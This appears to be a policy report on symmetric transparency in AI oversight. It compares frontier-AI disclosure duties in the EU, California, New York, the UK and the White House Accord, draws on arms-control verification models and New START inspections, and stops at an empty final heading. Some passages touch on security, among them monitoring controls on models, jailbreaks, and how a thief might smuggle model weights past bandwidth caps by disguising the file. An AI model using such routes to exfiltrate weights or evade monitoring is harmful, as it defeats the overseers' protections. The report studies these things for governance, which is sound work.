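# Symmetric transparency in AI oversight: checking governments and regulators as well as developers

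## What symmetric transparency means and what present rules require

Symmetric transparency means that every party with power over AI, public or private, is open to checks by others. The idea comes up in debates over frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most existing rules for these models require developers, the companies or public bodies that train them, to publish safety plans, report accidents and sometimes let outsiders test their products. The officials who receive the plans and reports mostly have no comparable duty to show what they did with them.

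Legislators had good reason to begin with developers, who knew things that nobody else did. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* made this case with two examples. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. The article argued that without binding law, disclosure was the only workable check on either company. Several places now have binding laws, and the information these require goes mostly to governments. Governments also test models, demand documents, use the same systems themselves and punish firms. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) recounts that in the weeks before a White House summit in September 2026, President Trump threatened developers with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried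 to slow AI development. A company facing that threat, or a voter wondering whether officials acted on it, has an interest in seeing what officials write down.

### The disclosures that can run between the parties

The parties are developers, governments and the public. "Governments" covers regulators and testing institutes, as well as the ministries, police forces and armies that use AI. The public is everyone else, including journalists, researchers and customers.

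Disclosure from developer to government is the most developed channel in theory. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national registry on the principle that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. Developers would have to file each frontier model's computing power, training data and number of parameters, along with the tests they ran and what they know of its capabilities and risks. The filings would be confidential to the government. Hadfield says the aim is "legibility to the state", as with a tax return, and treats public transparency as a separate project that can run in parallel. Commercial buyers would have to confirm that a model was registered, so officials could halt its use by suspending the registration. This design is sensible for a government that knows too little, but it would also let officials shut down an industry, and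 outsiders could not tell from confidential filings whether they had good reasons for doing so.

Developers usually disclose less to the public: a safety framework, a report at release and a summary of training data. Governments can also give developers information, such as the reasons for a demand or the results of a test. They can tell the public what they tested, what they found, which AI systems they run and whom they penalised. Members of the public can provide information through tips and complaints, but this is voluntary.

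*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to set up a channel between their governments for AI-related incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic about going further, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Such a channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither country's citizens need learn anything from it.

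The public owes no such disclosure in return. Developers and governments owe it because they hold power over people who never individually agreed to it and who are harmed when it goes wrong. A private person holds no such power over a ministry, and privacy helps protect that person from the ministry. The writer David Brin, in *The Transparent Society* (1998), was less worried about the public's exposure. He expected cameras to spread whatever anyone did, and thought citizens' best defence was being able to watch those who watch them. The security researcher Bruce Schneier replied in 2008 that mutual exposure between unequal parties leaves them unequal. In his example, a driver who sees a police officer's identity card gains far less than the officer who sees the driver's.

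Schneier's point seems right, and it implies that duties of disclosure should follow power. A person takes on such a duty only by doing something, not by being a member of the public. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may face a search warrant. An outside auditor who gains access to unreleased models has gained power and should leave a record of how they used it.

### Equal disclosure and matched accountability

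"Symmetric" transparency can mean equal disclosure or, more loosely, matched accountability. Equal disclosure requires each party to reveal the same kinds of information. Matched accountability requires that the use of each power leave a record that an independent party can check and act on. A restaurant hygiene inspector, for example, may open the fridges without notice, and a bad verdict can close the restaurant. Equal disclosure would entitle the cook to look through the inspector's fridge at home, which would not make the restaurant's food safer. Matched accountability would give the cook and the customers a dated report with reasons for the score, a right of appeal, and a second official who compares this inspector's scores with those of colleagues.

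The standard in the rest of this report is matched accountability. Equal disclosure is still useful where two parties hold the same power, such as two states that both train military models, or a government that trains its own frontier model while regulating companies that do the same.

The looser standard is weak because an agency can call almost anything a record, including an annual brochure. The definition therefore depends on its second half, which says that somebody independent must be able to check the record and do something if it is false.

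Democratic governments already answer to voters, courts and auditors, and in most democracies these checks are stronger than any a company faces. But these checks still depend on records of specific decisions, because courts and voters cannot respond to decisions they never hear of. Whether AI rules create those records must be assessed rule by rule.

### What arms control, open government and sousveillance contribute

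The idea of a verification regime comes from arms control. It consists of the rules, declarations, inspections and records that one party uses to check whether another keeps its commitments. A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it has or does, which inspectors then check. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, each side declared its strategic weapons and could make up to eighteen short-notice inspections a year. Each side accepted inspections because it could also inspect the other, though inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has drafted a similar agreement for AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that would track chips and evaluate models, and a council, at first just the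 US and China, that would approve challenge inspections. The agreement would cover any cluster equivalent to sixteen or more Nvidia H100 chips. Arms control is a good model for equal disclosure because the parties are alike, but it is less useful as a model for informing the public, since what inspectors learn generally stays between governments.

Freedom of information laws make disclosure the default for government records. Sweden passed the first in 1766, and the United States followed two centuries later. Under the American act, anyone may ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency normally has twenty working days to answer, must base any refusal on a listed exemption, and may have to defend the refusal in court. Officials who want secrecy must therefore justify it. This approach works only if officials have kept a record, and it does not reach companies directly.

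Sousveillance is the observation of those in authority by those under it. The standard example is a bystander filming an arrest. The engineer Steve Mann coined the word by replacing the French *sur* (over) in "surveillance" with *sous* (under). Sousveillance is the hardest of these checks to block because the bystander needs only a phone, whereas an arms inspector needs the host's consent and a records request needs an agency that answers. But it is badly suited to much of AI, where the important events happen inside data centres and government offices, out of public view. The nearest equivalents are employees who speak up and researchers who probe models already on sale.

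### How to map a regime

Five powers matter in most AI oversight: the power to train a model, to test it, to compel disclosure, to use AI on or for other people, and to punish. One can map a regime by asking the same questions about each power: what record using it leaves, who sees the record and how soon, who can check that the record is true and complete, and what happens if the holder of the power refuses to produce it.

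The questions are separate because a regime can pass some and fail others. A government laboratory may write an excellent test report that only its own minister reads. A regulator may publish every fine, but two years late. Officials and companies most easily skip the question about checking. A record is auditable if an independent party can later detect omission or alteration, which is rarely possible with a press release about a test. A duty is effectively voluntary if refusal has no consequence. Where only companies face consequences, the regime has an enforcement asymmetry, meaning that one party can be punished for breaking its duties and another cannot.

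Informal arrangements are hard to map this way. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The organisation chart has not changed, and an outsider who wants to know who now directs the testing has no document to ask for.

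### The European Union

The EU AI Act's (2024) duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, and must give usable information to companies that build on the model. Developers must also maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but those of some openly released models are exempt from some of these four duties.

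Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines of two days for grave disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen days for some other harms. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

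The Act also puts some duties on the Commission. When it demands documents or access to a model, it must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The Court of Justice can review its fines and cancel or change them. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate the AI Office and report to Parliament, but the office is part of the Commission, and the review is mainly about whether the office has enough power.

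These checks are real, but most of them protect the developer. A company that receives a badly reasoned demand will know that it is badly reasoned and can object. The Act does not oblige the AI Office to publish what its evaluations find, so a researcher who suspects that the office tested a model, found something worrying and took no action has no report to consult.

### California and New York

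California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework and post a report before it releases a new model. It must also send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents there, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must report an incident within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death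 or injury.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this structured transparency, meant to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Much of that evidence stays within government. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The Attorney General and the emergency office may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, the public gets a yearly summary of incidents, anonymised and aggregated.

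The rules for developers and the government differ most clearly in how each must treat someone who reports a problem. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for its staff and give an employee who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. According to the bill digest on Sidley, the emergency office must also open a channel through which any member of the public can report an incident. But the statute provides only that the office "may" review these reports, and it does not require the office to update the sender.

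Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but the act does not take effect until January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports follow California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure of who they are, which makes New York's law closer than California's to Hadfield's registry.

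The last negotiations changed who reads the filings. Under the original bill, the public would have seen a redacted safety protocol and the state Attorney General the full one. In the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law and receives developers' reports. That office can make rules, and New York's general administrative law normally requires public comment on proposed rules, so outsiders should be able to follow at least that part of its work. When Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she also announced that the office would report every year.

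### The White House Accord

The federal government has no equivalent statute. Instead, on September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a document known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's own title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Elon Musk signed for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI.

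The text commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to make sure the controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
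- An independent external auditor or evaluator, to assess whether the controls, in the wording that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes, "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are put right.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text says it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation.

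Deadlines followed on December 3, after officials met the companies, with SpaceX replacing xAI on the list. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that same day to review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the "critical areas" the controls must watch are undefined and that there is no penalty for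 missing a deadline.

The President signed the accord alongside the executives, but all four of its layers bind only the companies. Each company hires its own auditor, and the reports go to boards. The accord gives neither the public nor the government a right to read an audit.

Washington's side took shape afterwards in a task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. At its first official meeting on October 15, the task force adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that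 get round a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord contains no matching promise about how soon the government will tell anyone what it did with a warning.

Federal agencies test models under a separate arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and says it gives agencies no authority to approve or block a launch. CAISI also tests models but has stopped issuing public reports.

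### The United Kingdom, and the map as a whole

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without statutory powers, and it tests models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. It publishes a good deal of research and some findings on named models, but it chooses what to publish. As part of a government department, it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a general law that wasn't written for AI. Anyone can request a test report and, if refused on grounds of commercial confidence or national security, complain to the Information Commissioner. The Act may make the institute more open to outsiders' questions than any other body that tests frontier models.

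The duties on developers under these five regimes look like this.

| Regime | Record | Who sees it | How soon | Who can check it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, training-data summary, risk evaluations, incident reports | AI Office; the public sees the summary | Two weeks to notify a systemic-risk model; incidents without undue delay | AI Office, with its own evaluations | Fine, restriction or withdrawal |
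| California SB 53 | Safety framework, release report, internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | The public for the framework and release report; the emergency office for the rest | By release; 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if life is at risk | Attorney General | Civil penalty |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework, identity filing, incident reports | The public for the framework; the new state office for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | State office, Attorney General | Civil penalty |
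| White House Accord | Internal controls, audits, board reports | The company's board | Auditor hired by December 31; no date for the audit | The company's auditor | Nothing in the text |
| UK AI Security Institute | Model access and test results | The institute | By agreement | The institute | Nothing; the developer may decline |

The next table covers the government's powers. "Empty" means that the government holds the power, under the regime or from elsewhere, but the regime requires no record that outsiders could check. "No power" means that the regime doesn't grant the power and so needs no record.

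| Regime | Testing models | Compelling disclosure | Using AI | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Reasons to the developer; for the public, empty | Reasons to the developer; public list of systemic-risk models | Empty | Decision open to review in court |
| California SB 53 | No power | Yearly aggregate summary from 2027 | Empty | Lawsuit in open court |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No power | Public rulemaking; yearly report promised | Empty | Lawsuit in open court |
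| White House Accord | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Selected findings; information requests | No power | Empty | No power |

The column on use is empty because none of the five regimes written for the most capable models requires a government to record what it does with them. This partly reflects which rules the table includes. Other chapters of the EU Act cover public authorities that use high-risk systems, and a public body that put a general-purpose model on the European market would count as a developer, though the Act excludes military and national security systems.

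The accord's row is empty for another reason: on paper, the accord gives the government no powers. The surrounding facts suggest that the government has some in practice. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was investigating several of the signatories when they signed, and days later he joined the leadership of the task force that deals with them. Austin also observes that the companies' agreed meetings on safety standards look like a soft waiver of antitrust law, which developers had named as the main obstacle to coordinating on safety. The administration can choose which coordination to tolerate and which to prosecute.

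If that reading is right, the most valuable thing the government gave in September was a decision not to act. Laws on open records and judicial review generally handle such decisions poorly because they leave no record, unlike a prosecution, which produces a court file. A published antitrust exemption, with terms and an expiry date, would have let a rival company or a consumer group see what the government had permitted and challenge it.

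## Deciding how much each side must reveal

Anyone who writes a rule requiring checkable records must decide how much the records will show. A developer that shows an inspector too little can break the rules unnoticed, but showing everything would reveal secrets that a rival or a hostile state could use. Arms control negotiators have faced the same problem for a century and have often found no level of openness that both sides could accept.

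### A floor and a ceiling on openness

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, examine why rivals rarely agree to build fewer weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides would do better under such an agreement. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look. They set out to explain why states refuse to allow this.

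They answer that inspectors learn more than they need to check compliance. Someone who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum on what each side reveals, so that the chance of catching a cheat is high enough to make cheating not worthwhile. The security requirement sets a maximum, so that the watching side doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work.

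In the formal model, one state can arm in secret and another watches it. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If the attempt fails, the watcher still detects it with probability *τ*, which rises with openness. The first state will keep the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here *S* is what the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or a war, *W* is what the state could expect once armed, *V* is what it would get if punished for cheating, and *δ* discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the saving the state would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the weapons are finished or because the watcher catches the attempt.

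Greater openness makes this condition easier to meet, but it also raises what the watcher could gain by attacking. A second condition limits that gain. The watcher's payoff from attacking while the other state is open, plus the other state's payoff from shutting the inspectors out and arming, must not exceed the total value the two are bargaining over. Otherwise, at least one of them will break the agreement.

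States can do without inspections when spies and satellites already detect cheating well enough. An agreement is also always possible if inspections reveal nothing of military use, even when monitoring is imperfect and the temptation to cheat is strong. Agreement is hard when only inspections would catch cheating and they would also reveal military secrets.

### An illustration with invented numbers

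This example uses made-up numbers and much simpler arithmetic than Coe and Vaynman's. Let openness, *m*, run from 0 (the party shows nothing) to 1 (everything), and let it equal the chance of detection. A party gains 3 by cheating and loses 5 if caught. On average, then, it gains 3 − 5*m* by cheating, which falls to zero when *m* reaches 0.6, so the floor for openness is 0.6.

Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to the same party, and full openness would cost it 5 by exposing it to attack. If the cost rises in proportion to openness, the party gains from the agreement only while 5m is less than 4, so the ceiling is 0.8. Any level between 0.6 and 0.8 will do. If full openness would cost 8 instead, the ceiling drops to 0.5. At that level cheating still pays 0.5 on average, so no agreement works. (In the original model the ceiling depends on the watcher's temptation to attack, which the illustration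 turns into a simple cost to the party that discloses.)

Now let two countries watch each other. Both have a floor of 0.6, and the agreement is worth 4 to each. Full openness would cost Country A 5 and Country B 8, perhaps because B's AI laboratories share sites with its weapons programmes. Equal disclosure would set both at 0.6:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agreement | 4 | 4 |
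| Cost of openness at 0.6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Net result | 1 ahead | 0.8 behind |

B would refuse these terms even if it had no intention of cheating. A could save the agreement by giving B money or concessions worth between 0.8 and 1. But if B lost 10 from full openness, it would have a net loss of 2, which is more than A's whole gain could cover. Coe and Vaynman reach a similar result in an appendix where both sides can arm and inspect. If the trade-off is too severe for either side, no agreement is possible, however relaxed the other side is.

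The two countries could also look for a different way to check B. If a method caught cheating just as often but exposed half as much, B would lose 2.4 from the exposure and still come out 1.6 ahead. A would be just as well protected, even though B would show less than A does, which matched accountability allows but equal disclosure does not.

The same reasoning applies between a developer and the government institute that tests its models. If the institute published its exact test questions, developers could train their models to pass. Publishing the date and outcome of every test would reveal far less, and outsiders could still see when the institute had found a problem and done nothing. A developer's most dangerous secret is the model itself, which a thief could use immediately. A rule that made both of them publish "their testing materials" would benefit nobody, even though it treated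 them the same.

### What makes the trade-off severe

Weapons are easy to limit when they are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything else. Between the world wars the great powers capped their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the dockyard. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told which a factory was making, as they had in Germany after 1918. Britain rejected inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

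The trade-off also gets worse when inspecting one secret could expose another. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office in charge of concealing weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein's life. Inspectors had to examine it, but the United States was trying to overthrow Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, which American officials took as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq no longer had any, and the United States invaded in 2003.

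Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but this doesn't prove that the trade-off caused the races, and other scholars blame domestic politics for many of the same failures. The best evidence for the trade-off is probably the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, because the rivals and the weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed. The first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, produced no treaty. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, which the Soviet Union refused and American officials eventually decided they could not accept either. By 1987 the two sides had settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could pick out a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the others. The new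 inspections were not the only reason for the agreement, because the Soviet leadership had also concluded that its generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A government agency that resists disclosure today may have the same motive, and embarrassment should not count towards the ceiling.

AI has both features that make agreement hard. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a customer service chatbot, and without special tools, an inspector beside a computer learns essentially nothing about what it is computing (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification*, 2025). To check whether a developer is following the rules, the inspector may need to see the developer's code and data, which are the secrets it most wants to keep. Cryptographic and hardware tools can already ease this problem for low-sensitivity computations,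 but the Initiative expects that tools for the most sensitive ones will take a few years of intense work.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a simpler remedy, in which a third party sees everything and reveals only whether each side is complying. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried something close to this. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff saw confidential evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to tell readers whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. Readers learned what METR thought and how much they had to take on trust, but they could not check most of the reasoning.

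### Four options for AI research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Neither government trusts the other, so each must be able to see how the other uses its computing power. The plan also aims to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and to keep advanced AI available to the public. The plan compares four levels of openness.

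The most open is total research transparency, which the plan recommends. It separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres only run approved models for customers. Research data centres, where companies train new models, sort their information into three stores:

- A closed store holds the weights, some training data and a few other sensitive items. No human can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
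- An internal store holds nearly everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People on the site can read it, and anyone outside can request material from it.
- A public store records whatever enters or leaves the site, including the answers to those requests.

American and Chinese auditors use their own monitoring devices to make sure that companies log their work. Members of the public can buy computing time on the site and run experiments as the companies' own researchers do. To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second and auctions the bandwidth. The cap alone is a modest barrier, because a thief with the whole channel could send a one-terabyte file in about twelve days. But the public store would hold a copy of everything sent, so the thief would also have to disguise the file.

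Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded boundary along with the computers. Auditors from both countries work there too and write reports, which the two sides redact before release. Finished weights leave the boundary for the inference data centres. Researchers can leave too, and according to the plan, most leaks would probably come from what they remember.

Algorithmic security closes that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and forbidding them to communicate with anyone outside. Even a short report could carry hidden data, so only finished weights leave the site. People outside must then rely on a few isolated auditors, who cannot tell anyone much about what they see.

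A shutdown bans all large-scale AI research. Governments would enforce it with physical inspections and declarations of computing power, much as in MIRI's draft agreement, and would not need to look at anyone's code.

| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Share of algorithms that leaks | New models allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost all research, to anyone; finished weights, to inference centres | 67% | Yes |
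| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished weights and researchers | 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Finished weights | 14% | Yes |
| Shutdown | No large-scale research takes place | No estimate | No |

The plan describes these percentages as very rough, and the people who estimated them say they are not security experts, but the recommendation still depends on them. If filtered transparency leaks 47 percent, then opening everything to the public leaks only another 20 points, and it lets thousands of outsiders look for mistakes in a company's safety case. If good security could hold the filtered figure to 20 percent, secrecy would prevent much more leakage. The choice also depends on whether it seems worse to leak algorithms that help covert projects or to leave regulation to a small group of officials who get their technical advice from the companies they regulate. The plan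 treats bad regulation as the greater danger.

It also claims that publicity would restrain governments. Suppose a regulator bans a company's model, and the company says the ban is political revenge. Under present rules, outsiders can hardly tell who is right. If the training records were open, a court or a rival laboratory could compare the banned model with others the regulator had allowed. A government would also find it harder to get a company to secretly train a model to favour the ruling party, because the records of that training would be public. Under filtered transparency, the auditors might miss such a bias, or share it and not report it.

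This argument is good but limited, because it relies on developers' records. Those records would show that a regulator had treated two similar models differently, but not the phone call that explained why. They also would not show how an army or a police force used a model after its release. The plan acknowledges that the American and Chinese governments could defeat the scheme by agreeing to keep secrets from everyone else.

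The plan also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish every result. It expects leading developers to object to giving away their advantage, and much of the US executive branch to object to giving it to China. In the discussion of the plan's launch, one reader questioned whether openness would slow the race as much as hoped, since the first company to use an idea still gains from being first. Another warned that nobody can take back published research, and that people this unsure of the right policy should prefer a reversible one.

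*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes working under the current arrangements. For a recent report on several companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months only a small group within METR could discuss the confidential answers, and new considerations came up as soon as more people could join in. The essay nevertheless predicts that total transparency will fail politically, because it would wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China, and that third-party auditing is more likely.

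### Sharing models between developers

Under a narrower proposal, internal model transparency, a company that began using a new model for its own work would have to offer that model to researchers at rival companies, and possibly to trusted evaluators. It could keep its code, data and methods to itself.

The proposal is meant to weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best scientific data. At present, Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and deny DeepMind the same help. Under the proposal, DeepMind could combine Anthropic's coding model with its own data and build the better science model. A model that speeds up research would help a company's rivals as much as the company itself, so companies would have less reason to invest in one.

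The proposal needs much less monitoring than AI 2040's scheme. An inspector would only have to confirm that rivals get the same model as the company's own staff. One country could adopt the rule without a treaty. Outside safety teams could also examine models before release. Supporters suggest, for example, that Anthropic or DeepMind might have found problems that OpenAI missed in its unreleased model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

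A company could cheat, though, by giving rivals a weakened version or charging an absurd price, and outsiders would struggle to find out which models it uses internally. Supporters accept that the rule could speed up AI development at first by helping weaker companies catch up, and that companies would keep building coding models anyway because customers pay so much for them. The rule would also equalize disclosure only among companies, telling the public little and putting no duty on governments.

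### The case for keeping algorithms secret

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain what a country might lose through openness. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country that obtained two years of a rival's discoveries could match its results with about an eighth of the chips it would otherwise need. Some techniques for improving a finished model are also cheap enough for a small team to apply to models that anyone can download, which might give dangerous abilities to people who could never train a model themselves. The case for total research transparency is weakest for these techniques, because inspectors can watch a large data centre but not everyone who has downloaded a model.

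But secrecy is hard to achieve. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. The report's highest level of protection calls for isolated facilities, on-site living quarters, limits on travel, and a ban on staff moving between the most sensitive projects. Even with these measures, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that the system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They take no position on which algorithms deserve protection and call the wider question highly contested.

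Moderate secrecy may therefore keep out the public better than it keeps out spies. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer or tap a phone, but a university researcher who wants to check a safety claim cannot. This weakens the case for withholding algorithms from independent auditors, who add only a few people to the many who already know. It gives less support to publishing everything at once, because even a poorly kept secret can delay a rival or a criminal.

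Delayed publication may be a better compromise than choosing permanently between secrecy and openness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some discoveries give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A developer could show a new method to auditors immediately and publish it once the advantage had faded, on a date it does not control. A government institute could do the same with its test questions, publishing each set after it stops using them so that outsiders could judge whether the tests were any good.

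## Running inspections that apply to both sides

Once two parties have settled how much each will reveal, someone has to carry out the inspections. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, is a useful example because the two countries were equals and left little to an inspector's discretion. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the negotiators even agreed that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

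### An inspection from declaration to dispute

Each country began by declaring what it had. Twice a year it sent the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between updates it notified the other of changes. Russia, for instance, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. Every missile had its own identification number, so an inspector who found a number in the wrong place knew the declaration contained an error.

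Inspectors then checked the declarations on site. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could make ten visits a year to bases with weapons ready for use and eight to places, such as storage depots, that held only out-of-service missiles and launchers.

A team of up to ten people visiting a missile base gave at least 32 hours' notice that it was coming, but named the base only after landing. The host then had an hour to stop missiles from leaving the base and 24 hours to get the team there. If more than half of the base's missiles were away, the inspectors could choose another base, or go home without using up one of their ten visits. Otherwise, the host gave them a written list of how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile to see opened. The host had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which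 one the inspectors would pick, so any false figure risked being caught.

The design of a warhead is secret, so the host could cover the warheads as long as the inspectors could still count them. Under this approach, called managed access, the host may shield sensitive items but must answer the inspector's question in some other way. The host also examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport to make sure it could do only what the inspection required. Only the host could take photographs, at the inspectors' request. If nobody could explain an object, its photograph went into the inspection report, and each side kept a copy. Disputes went to a joint commission that had to meet at least twice a year.

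In practice, the United States and Russia kept pace with each other's inspections under New START. Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator, told reporters in February 2012 that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare one about a day later (Air & Space Forces Magazine). By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The public saw very little of this, because the United States could publish its own figures but not Russia's detailed data, and inspectors had to stay silent even after they left the job.

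### How the New START inspections ended

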